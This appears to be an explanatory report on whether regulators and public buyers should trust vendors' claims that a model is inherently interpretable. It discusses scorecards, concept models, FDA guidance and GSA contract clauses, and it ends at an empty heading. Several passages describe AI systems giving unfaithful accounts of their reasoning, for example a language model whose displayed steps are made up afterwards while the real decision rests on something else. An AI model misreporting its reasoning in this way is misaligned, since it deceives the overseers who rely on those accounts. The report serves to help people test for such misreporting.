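# Should regulators accept a vendor's claim that its model is inherently interpretable?

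## What does a vendor claim when it calls a model inherently interpretable?

A vendor that calls its machine-learning model inherently interpretable is claiming that a person can understand the model by reading its weights, rules or examples, without a second program to explain them. The opposite is a black box, a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or a trade secret. A lender or a hospital can still give reasons for a black box's decisions, but a separate method has to produce them afterwards. These reasons are called a post-hoc explanation. The label "inherently interpretable" is a selling point mainly where a decision can hurt someone who may want to know why, as in credit, medicine and criminal justice. Someone, here called the examiner, then has to judge whether the label is true. The examiner may be a regulator, a public buyer, a bank's own model validator or an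 outside auditor.

### One loan, decided two ways

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) built a credit scorecard from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The scorecard fits in five lines and estimates the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. For example, an invented applicant is 40, uses 60 per cent of the available revolving credit (mostly credit cards), has nine open credit lines and no mortgage, and once paid a debt more than a month late.

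| Line on the scorecard | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | 0 |
| Revolving credit in use | 1 per 10 per cent, up to 15 | 6 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 | 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 | 0 |
| Any past delinquency | +9 | 9 |
| Total | | 16 |

A second table converts totals into risks: 2.8 per cent for 9 points or fewer, 14.0 per cent for 10 to 14, 26.8 per cent for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90 per cent. A lender who tolerates a risk of 10 per cent flags everyone with 10 points or more, including this applicant. The applicant can check all of this by hand. Paying the cards down to zero would leave 10 points, which is still too many, but removing the late payment would leave 7. If the late payment never happened, the applicant knows that successfully disputing it would change the result.

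Now suppose the lender uses a neural network, which passes the same inputs through layers of arithmetic with a very large number of fitted weights. The only output a person can use is the risk, so the lender adds an explanation method, often Shapley explanations, which divide a prediction among the inputs. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes the idea as explaining one model through another, in which a simpler model approximates the network near a single applicant's inputs and the lender reports the simpler model's terms as the reasons.

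The numbers on the printout depend on choices that play no part in the lending decision, even though it may look just like the scorecard, with points for the late payment and for the cards. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows this for boosted trees, another complex kind of credit model. Its simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53 per cent of revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the worse score. When the comparison was with narrow passes who had more similar delinquency histories, revolving credit contributed most, though neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed. Picking out the "main" reason on a scorecard also requires deciding whom to compare the applicant with, but the scorecard's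 points don't change with that decision. LIME, a rival method that tries out random variations of the input, can give different reasons from one run to the next, according to earlier work cited in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026).

### The models that carry the label

Scorecards are linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, lists health records and credit risk among their uses. An additive model replaces the fixed weight with a curve for each input, so risk can rise with age and then level off. *InterpretML* (2019) presents one such model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which uses each curve as a lookup table and adds terms for pairs of inputs that act together.

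Small decision trees and rule lists consist of if-then statements. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The complete model predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

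Images have no ready-made inputs to put on a card. A prototype network instead scores an image by its similarity to stored training examples and shows those examples as its reasons. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained one on 200 bird species, with ten stored image patches for each. Given a photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network finds the part of the photo that best matches each stored patch and scores how close the match is (3.95 for a clay-coloured sparrow's head, 1.45 for a Brewer's sparrow's head). It then takes a weighted sum of the scores for each species.

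A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, then predicts the answer from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that scores a knee X-ray on ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and grades the arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can correct that score, and the model then recalculates the grade.

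The newest family is language models. Some write out their reasoning before they answer, and others display concepts. The company Guide Labs describes one of the latter, Steerling-8B, in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model breaks the score of each output word into contributions from a large library of labelled concepts, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for.

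### What the word can mean

The case for preferring such models owes much to Rudin, who distinguishes explaining a black box from building an interpretable model in the first place. An explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation can misdescribe how the black box works. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An imitation could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, and a defendant given that explanation would wrongly believe that the black box uses race. An interpretable model avoids the problem because the model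 itself is the explanation.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a model. A narrower statement, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects to such statements for other reasons, including that the smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from person to person. The same reasoning underlies a proposal for a legal rule against black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists.

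Rudin says there can never be a single definition of interpretability, and describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" to suit somebody's use or the structure of the subject. By that description, a vendor could call a five-line scorecard interpretable, but also a large model with one modest restriction, such as a requirement that its estimate always rise as a certain input rises.

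*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable". It can mean that a person could work through the entire calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that the training procedure is well understood, for example because it provably always reaches the same solution (algorithmic transparency). Many people also use the word for post-hoc explanations. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear model with thousands of engineered inputs trains predictably, but nobody could do its calculation by hand. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable just because of their type, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead,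 because vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

Anyone who claims interpretability, Lipton concludes, should fix a specific definition. Guide Labs is a vendor that has done it. For Madsen and colleagues a model qualifies if:

- the displayed variables take part in computing the output;
- they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody edits them;
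- the edits stay within conditions that training prepared the model for;
- each label accurately describes its variable;
- the variables together account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

They add that they do not claim humans can understand the entire model. A buyer who had heard only the phrase "inherently interpretable" would probably have assumed they did.

### Four parts of the claim

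An examiner can usefully divide the claim into four parts, because each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is readable form, which means that the model has components a person can read, such as weights, rules, examples or named concepts. All the families above have it, since a model without it could not be sold as inherently interpretable.

The second is faithfulness, which means that the model computes its output only from the parts shown. An X-ray model could send the image down two separate paths, one ending in scores for bone spurs and joint space, the other in an arthritis grade. It would look the same on screen as a concept bottleneck model. But a radiologist who corrected the bone spur score would see no change in the grade, because the grade doesn't depend on it, as Koh and colleagues say of such designs. A language model's written reasoning may be unfaithful in the same way.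 Madsen and colleagues note that ordinary training does not tie the text to the computation that produces the answer.

Grounding, the third part of the claim, means that each component of the model responds to what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model does use the variable, and editing it has the predicted effect, so the display is faithful. But the label is incomplete, and a reader who relies on it will miss that gender affected the output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports grounding failures in real models, with concept scores that corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input.

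The gender example is a case of leakage, where information about the answer reaches the output without the named concepts expressing it. Leakage can travel inside the concept scores, as it does here, or through a hidden channel around them, which would also break faithfulness. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that when the named concepts are too few to settle the answer, well-built leaky models can look as good as others on the usual measures, and experts can still correct their concepts. The paper argues that it is then unclear in what sense these models are less interpretable. This is a fair objection to critics who leave "interpretable" undefined. It is much weaker once grounding is a separate requirement, because a "sports" score that changes with gender fails that requirement whatever the other measures show.

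A model with readable form but neither faithfulness nor grounding has only surface structure.

The fourth part is usefulness, meaning that the intended reader can use the display to predict outputs, find errors or contest a decision. In a linear credit model with 2,000 plainly named inputs, every weight contributes to the score and every input is what its name says, but an applicant can do nothing with the full list. A bank's validator with a computer may find the same list adequate. For this reason, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. Guide Labs' five conditions cover faithfulness and grounding but do not specify a reader or a task.

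An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A successful user study therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

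A model can pass on all four parts and still be wrong about the world. Lipton recalls a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using it to decide who needs treatment first would have been dangerous.

### Why the evidence usually stops at readable form

A vendor can demonstrate readable form with a screenshot or a page of rules. Testing faithfulness requires changing the displayed parts and watching the output. Testing grounding requires fresh data in which the labelled feature varies separately from everything that normally accompanies it, and testing usefulness requires people with a task to perform. Even careful researchers skip some of these tests. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the units of their bird network respond to recognisable features, because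 that would have required a large and finely labelled dataset. They point instead to a qualitative likeness between the network's reasoning and a human's. Koh and colleagues did measure how accurately their models predict each concept, but warn in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can still score well. In their bird data, all birds of a species carried the same concept labels, so a model that recognised the species from other cues could get "wing colour" right without using the wing.

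Vendors and researchers often offer an argument from the model's design instead of tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, call the explanations of an early prototype network "loyal to what the network actually computes". For a scorecard, this argument is as good as a proof, because the points are the whole calculation. For a prototype network, it covers only the final step, in which the similarity scores enter the sum. Those scores come from a deep network that nobody can read. Chen and colleagues infer that when two patches lie close together in that network's internal space, they share a visual concept. The whole display depends on this inference, which the design does not guarantee.

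No one has been in a position to require more of vendors, either. Merry and colleagues found no agreed test of inherent explainability. Some model types count as explainable by convention, and the working standard is "we know it when we see it", which, they note, no one can audit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that examiners should treat a claim of inherent interpretability as unproven and test it for faithfulness as they would any post-hoc explanation.

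A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a model that customers could then run for free. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin observes that, going by its documentation, it would count as interpretable if its owner did not keep it secret. When a vendor keeps its model secret and gives an examiner only the display, the examiner can confirm that the display is readable but cannot check what produced it.

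## How does medical device review treat the claim?

In the United States, software that shows doctors the reasons for its recommendations can be exempt from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software meant to help diagnose or treat disease as a device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises clinicians by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, FDA has since divided such software into "device" decision support, which it regulates, and "non-device" decision support, which is exempt. A vendor can sell an exempt product to hospitals without FDA review, so it has a lot to gain from saying that clinicians can follow the model.

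### The four criteria

FDA explains how it reads the exemption in a final guidance document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Software has to meet all four of the criteria that FDA (2026) takes from the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
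2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

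Only the fourth criterion resembles a claim of interpretability, though the statute doesn't use that word. It concerns what the vendor intends the software to do, which is easier to assert than what the software achieves.

### What FDA asks vendors to describe

FDA recommends that a vendor meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The vendor should also list the inputs, say how to obtain them and explain why they matter. A plain-language summary should cover the general method, the data it relies on and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. A vendor may also meet the criterion in some other way.

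Two of FDA's examples show how much the exemption depends on what the vendor discloses. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient, one for cancer drugs and the other for depression, and FDA describes no difference in their algorithms. The cancer program can be exempt because its vendor identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and tells the doctor which ones most closely match the patient. The depression program is a device because its vendor withholds the full reports and doesn't say which studies match.

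A black box can qualify, because FDA includes machine learning in its list of methods that a vendor might summarise and asks for adequate background information regardless of whether the software is complex or proprietary. A vendor that thoroughly documented a neural network could do better than one that published a five-line scorecard without saying whose data it came from.

A third example bears most closely on how a model decides. The program reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its vendor trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the program fails the fourth criterion. The doctor can't tell which items in the record it considers, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. The doctor also gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

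The vendor could fix that last defect by adding a list of key variables to the screen. For an additive model, the list could come from the terms of the sum, but for a neural network it could come from a post-hoc explanation method, whose ranking might shift as it did for the credit applicant. The guidance contains no test of faithfulness, and FDA doesn't ask the vendor to show that the listed variables are the ones the model used. On grounding, FDA asks only that clinicians be able to understand the inputs. On usefulness, it says that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion.

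This is defensible when software matches patients to a published guideline, because the doctor can open the guideline and check whether it supports the recommendation. How the program reached the recommendation hardly matters, since the justification is in the guideline. Several of FDA's examples of software that passes work this way, including one that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. This is much harder to defend for a model that learned its weights from patient records, because the only "basis" the doctor can review may be the vendor's account of the model, and reviewing that account carefully doesn't help if it is false.

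### Why a readable model can still be a device

The first criterion concerns the type of input, so a model that analyses images fails it however readable the model is. The concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays would be a device even if every concept score were perfect and a radiologist could correct all of them. FDA also counts photographs as medical images if the software analyses them for a medical purpose.

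A radiologist's written description of an image, on the other hand, is medical information. If a radiologist typed in the ten clinical signs by hand, the second half of the arthritis model could pass the first criterion on its own, since it would never process the X-ray. This is a sensible place to draw the line for interpretability, because nobody can interpret the step that converts pixels into "bone spur", although FDA doesn't defend the line in those terms.

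The line makes less sense for simple signals. FDA treats repeated measurements as a "pattern", such as when a program examines five successive intervals between heartbeats and recommends follow-up testing if the rhythm looks irregular. A cardiologist could check a rule over five numbers by hand, but the program is still a device. FDA also treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, though it counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, whatever it displays, because the third criterion requires the user to be a health care professional.

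That criterion also normally rules out software that gives one specific answer instead of options. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA pairs its examples with altered versions that it would regulate.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the altered version |
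|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event within the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
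| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The cardiovascular predictor could be the same scorecard in both columns, with the same inputs but different points. It would be equally readable in both, but the time available to read it would differ.

Urgency matters under the fourth criterion because, FDA reasons, a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a device even if it gives a complete and truthful list of reasons. In this report's terms, FDA is judging usefulness to the reader, since a doctor in an emergency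 can make little use of a display that would help in planning next month's treatment.

FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the January revision moved it to the fourth and left FDA's overall approach the same. The National Law Review found a leftover passage that still treated urgency as a failure of the third criterion, and FDA deleted such references when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Covington points out that FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA's examples don't settle the question. It classes a program that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, although a doctor with a day's warning might have time to review the reasons.

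### What FDA asks when the software is a device

Software that fails any of the criteria falls under the ordinary device rules, unless FDA chooses not to enforce them. For many products, the vendor must then file a submission before selling. The most common kind discussed in FDA's documents is the 510(k), in which the vendor shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A new type of device can instead go through a procedure called De Novo. FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what the agency would like to see in submissions for AI products.

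The draft gives FDA far more information about the model than a buyer usually gets. The vendor should describe the architecture, inputs, features, parameters and training in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. An examiner with that description could see whether an X-ray model had a hidden path that bypassed its concept scores. FDA says it wants the information to understand how the device works, find its limitations and sources of bias, and decide what performance testing it needs. FDA does not ask the vendor to show that the displayed reasons produce the output.

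Most of the evidence in a device review concerns performance. FDA wants vendors to fix the study plan in advance, keep the test data from the developers, and generally collect it at sites that did not supply training data. It suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also wants vendors to report results with confidence intervals and break them down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment.

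These tests give only indirect evidence about grounding. FDA warns that if every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, a model can learn to recognise rulers. It would then look accurate on any test set with the same flaw. Data from new sites would expose the mistake only if dermatologists there don't also place rulers beside suspicious moles. A unit labelled "irregular border" could therefore respond to rulers without affecting the reported accuracy.

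Two other items in the draft could be used to test the displayed parts. FDA says vendors should validate all of a device's outputs, and a concept score on the screen is arguably an output. For devices that resemble questionnaires and measure something hard to define, FDA may also want evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. An examiner could reasonably ask for the same evidence about each named concept. Accuracy on the concept labels would not be enough, as the bird data showed. FDA itself does not apply either idea to the inner parts of a model.

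When a device assists a doctor, FDA may put more weight on how well the two perform together. In medical imaging this usually means a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the device. Such a study can show that the device helps, but not whether the reasons it displays contribute, because the clinicians who see the reasons also see the prediction. Testing that would require a third condition in which clinicians see only the prediction.

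### Explanations as a source of risk

FDA treats a model's explanations partly as a risk. An appendix on transparency says that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but that they "could also significantly mislead users" if the vendor hasn't designed and validated them well for the people who will use them. Vendors should therefore validate them "through appropriate testing", which FDA does not define. A vendor could read this as a request for a user survey, and an examiner who cared about faithfulness could equally read it as a request for an intervention on the model.

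The same appendix mentions research in which suitable transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That helps vendors, but it is weak evidence that the information is correct, because the imaginary system with the random highlights would also have made people more willing to use it.

FDA asks vendors to include user misunderstanding in their risk assessments. Users may not realise that a device performs differently on different subtypes of a disease, or they may be unable to follow the logic behind an output. The vendor should explain how it controls these risks, for instance through the labelling or the screen design. But telling users about a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control it. By the same reasoning, a readable display wouldn't make it acceptable for a model to fail badly for one group of patients.

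Under the draft, vendors should use the labelling to tell users that the device contains AI, what inputs it takes, what the output means and how to use it. They should also describe the model's architecture at a high level, describe the development and test data, and report the performance figures and known limitations. If the device shows extra metrics or visualisations to put its output in context, vendors should explain those too. A vendor can explain what a heatmap is supposed to mean without showing that the model used the highlighted area.

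The nearest thing to an official view of inherently interpretable models is in an FDA appendix on usability. FDA writes that a simple decision tree is generally easy for users to follow, but that it may not be feasible to give them a complete understanding of a deep neural network's recommendation, even with full information about inputs, nodes and weights. Users then can't easily verify the device's recommendations, which makes errors of use and interpretation more likely. The difficulty grows when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, or when it changes through updates.

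FDA is right about simple trees, but it gives no size at which a tree stops being easy to follow, and Lipton's objection to judging models by their type applies to a tree with thousands of branches. The appendix also does not exempt the vendor of a tree from any requirement. Every vendor whose device needs a submission must analyse the tasks users perform. If an error in one of those tasks could cause serious harm, the vendor must run a human factors validation, which tests the product in representative use to find the mistakes people make. For less dangerous tasks, a vendor may choose to test usability to support its claim that a risk is under control. That test should show that users can find the information, understand it and apply it in actual clinical decisions.

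Usefulness thus gets the most attention of the four parts, and FDA describes it in practical terms. The guidance is still a draft, however, and even the final version will only make recommendations. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put its completion on the B-list, for documents the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had moved it to its top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

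Rules for devices that use generative AI, such as language models, are at an earlier stage. On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the proposal as "competency-based". The term suggests that FDA would look mainly at what a device can do, and that a vendor's claims about visible reasoning would be judged separately or not at all.

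### A shared definition of explainability

In 2024 FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on a set of principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document defines a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result, or about the basis for a decision. It defines "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain this logic in a way that a person can understand. Both are aspects of transparency, which also covers the device's intended use, development and performance.

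This definition doesn't distinguish a model that is its own explanation from a black box with a post-hoc explanation attached. It is also about how well a person can understand the logic, which is closer to usefulness than to faithfulness. Taken literally, information about how a device reached a result has to be true, because a false account isn't information about that. But the principles provide no way to tell a true account from one that is only plausible.

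The agencies' principles do not require a vendor to explain its model's logic. They call sharing the logic valuable when it is "available and easily understood", because it helps people assess an output critically when deciding on a patient's care. A vendor whose model has no understandable logic can still follow the principles by communicating everything else they call for. The principles are statements of good practice, and they do not require extra proof from a vendor that calls its product interpretable.

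### IDx-DR: a readable design and an accuracy trial

In April 2018 the FDA used its De Novo procedure to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. It was the first authorised AI device to give a screening result without a clinician also having to interpret the image.

The system's design seems to address criticisms of black-box models. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues described it in their 2018 report of the main trial. The system has separate detectors for the lesions that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. This structure is close to that of a concept bottleneck model. Abràmoff has defended this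 kind of design by arguing that its parts correspond to signs clinicians already recognise.

The trial instead tested the system's accuracy. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of an independent centre that specialises in grading retinal photographs. The system detected 87.2 per cent of the participants who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not. The preset targets were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

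This is good evidence that the system works in the kind of clinic where people would use it. It does little to show whether the haemorrhage detector responds only to haemorrhages, or whether correcting that detector would change the final result as expected. Staff in a primary care clinic also could not have made much use of the design, because the device displayed one of two messages, and neither listed the lesions. One message was that the device had detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist. The other was that the result was negative and the patient should be screened again in twelve months.

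FDA could authorise IDx-DR without settling whether it was interpretable, because the product's purpose was to give a correct referral. Some people support this approach, while others want medical models to be interpretable regardless. A hospital that sees "FDA authorised" beside "explainable by design" in a brochure should not assume that the authorisation covers the second claim.

### What the public summaries disclose

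A hospital that wants to check a vendor's claim would probably start with the summary that FDA publishes for an authorised device. In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 46.1 per cent gave detailed results from performance studies, and 1.9 per cent linked to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness. The ages of the study participants were missing from 81.6 per cent, and only 3.6 per cent reported race or ethnicity. Vendors may have told FDA much more in confidence, since the review covered only the public summaries. But an outsider who can't find out how accurate a device is, or on whom the vendor tested it, has little chance of checking whether the reasons it displays are faithful.

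FDA's draft would improve matters somewhat. It encourages vendors to include in the summary a model card, which is a short standard description of the model, its data, its performance and its limits. In the draft's invented example, a convolutional neural network screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The device finds 87 per cent of cases, 56 per cent of its positive results are correct, and its training data came from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks. A table compares the device with its predecessor on intended use, inputs, output, training reference and performance. It has no row for how either model reaches its result, so a vendor could replace an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one and the table would not show the change.

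## What must a vendor show a public buyer, and what follows if the claim is false?

Unlike FDA, which has to apply the same rules to every vendor, a public buyer such as a city or a public hospital can write its own. It can define "interpretable" in the contract, test the product before paying for it, and keep testing it afterwards. But the standard terms that governments have drawn up mostly require documents and on-screen explanations, and leave each buyer to find out whether the explanations are true.

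### What US agencies ask for

Under memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, federal agencies should write AI contracts that settle who owns the data, make it possible to switch vendors, and let the agency monitor the system's performance and risks. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and write an impact assessment before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies get the information they need for the test and the assessment through the contract.

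These duties apply to a scorecard that ranks benefit claims as much as to a chatbot, but OMB doesn't require agencies to buy interpretable models. An agency that can't inspect a model's internals can test it by sending queries and checking the answers. These tests may show whether the rankings are accurate, but they can't establish that the reasons on the screen produced the rankings.

Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers only large language models. It implements an executive order requiring agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model card or something similar, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model, and whether a reseller has changed it.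 A vendor could provide all of this without ever checking whether the reasoning its model displays is what produced the model's answers.

OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. This is understandable, since the weights may be a vendor's most valuable asset and most contracting officers couldn't use them. But without the weights or some other access to the model's internals, an agency's experts can't alter the displayed parts and see whether the output changes. Buyers also shouldn't apply this advice to other kinds of models, such as scorecards. A scorecard's weights are its points, so a buyer who can't see them has nothing to interpret.

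### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through. In March 2026 it released a draft clause, number 552.239-7001, for contracts involving AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) dealt mainly with the protection of government data, but a paragraph on human oversight dealt with how a system gets from input to output. If the system used reasoning, retrieval or "agentic processes" along the way, it had to summarise the intermediate steps. At minimum the summary had to cover:

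- the intermediate actions and decision points;
- which model handled the request, and why;
- how the system retrieved its data, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

Suppose an official asks such a system whether a firm qualifies for a grant. The summary might report that the system searched the agency's rules, found three passages, compared the firm's turnover with the limit, and concluded that the firm was too large. The official can open the passages and check the arithmetic, which is useful. But the system may have based its answer on something else in the application, such as the firm's address, and produced the part about turnover afterwards, and the official couldn't tell this from the summary.

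The draft therefore required a display but did not itself require proof that the display was faithful. Some items in the summary are more reliable than others. Ordinary software can log which database the system searched without relying on the model's description of its own behavior. The "decision points" and the rationale for choosing a model may depend entirely on that description.

The paragraph on documentation didn't require a vendor to test its explanations. On request, the contractor had to provide "existing commercial documentation" on matters that included the system's decision-making processes and logic. A vendor that had never tested its explanations would have no test results to provide.

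The most useful provision for an examiner, in another part of the draft, let the government run automated tests at any time on the system as officials used it, and required the contractor to supply the tools. GSA could choose the benchmarks and keep them secret, and the benchmarks could measure bias, truthfulness, safety and any "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could have used this right to test explanations by submitting the grant application many times, changing only the address, and looking for cases where the decision changed but the stated reasons never mentioned the address. Such cases would be good evidence that the summary was unfaithful. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it was faithful, because the agency can only try the changes it thinks of.

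It is less clear what would have happened to a vendor that failed. The government could suspend the system until the contractor dealt with "performance issues", but the parties could have disputed whether a misleading summary counted as one. The contractor was liable for the cost of shutting the system down only if the agency ended the contract over a breach of the unbiased AI principles.

### Industry's objections and the final text

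*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the revised draft that GSA published on 17 June with the March version. The revision kept the summary of intermediate steps and the government's right to run its own benchmarks, but it applied only where a large language model processed government data. It therefore no longer covered most of the models that vendors call inherently interpretable, such as scorecards and prototype networks. The revision also protected trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

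Contractors still objected. Many build products on other companies' language models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these firms cannot compel a developer to disclose intermediate steps and cannot document the "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters" of a model whose internals they have never seen. It wanted GSA to limit the duty to information that the contractor holds, and to accept whatever documentation the developer already publishes. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also names some large companies, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among the critics of the unbiased AI principles and of the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

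The Coalition is right about the limits of what its members can know. But a reseller that can't see how a model works also can't vouch for the model's explanations. A buyer should give no weight to the word "interpretable" in that reseller's bid unless the developer vouches for the claim.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual acquisition rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. The clause covers chatbots, agentic systems and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI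 Contract Clause*.

GSA's final wording is weaker on explanations than the March draft, but clearer about their limits. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes a duty to summarise the system's recorded actions, routing decisions and sources, to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If the product lacks a required capability when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can promise its best efforts to develop it and offer an alternative in the meantime. Zava quotes the clause as saying that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so a vendor can't cite compliance with this clause as evidence that its model is interpretable.

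The government kept its right to run benchmarks on the live system, though the contractor now only has to make "best efforts" to provide the tools. The government can also suspend a model at any time. If it terminates for cause, Will reports, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

### Canada, the EU and the UK

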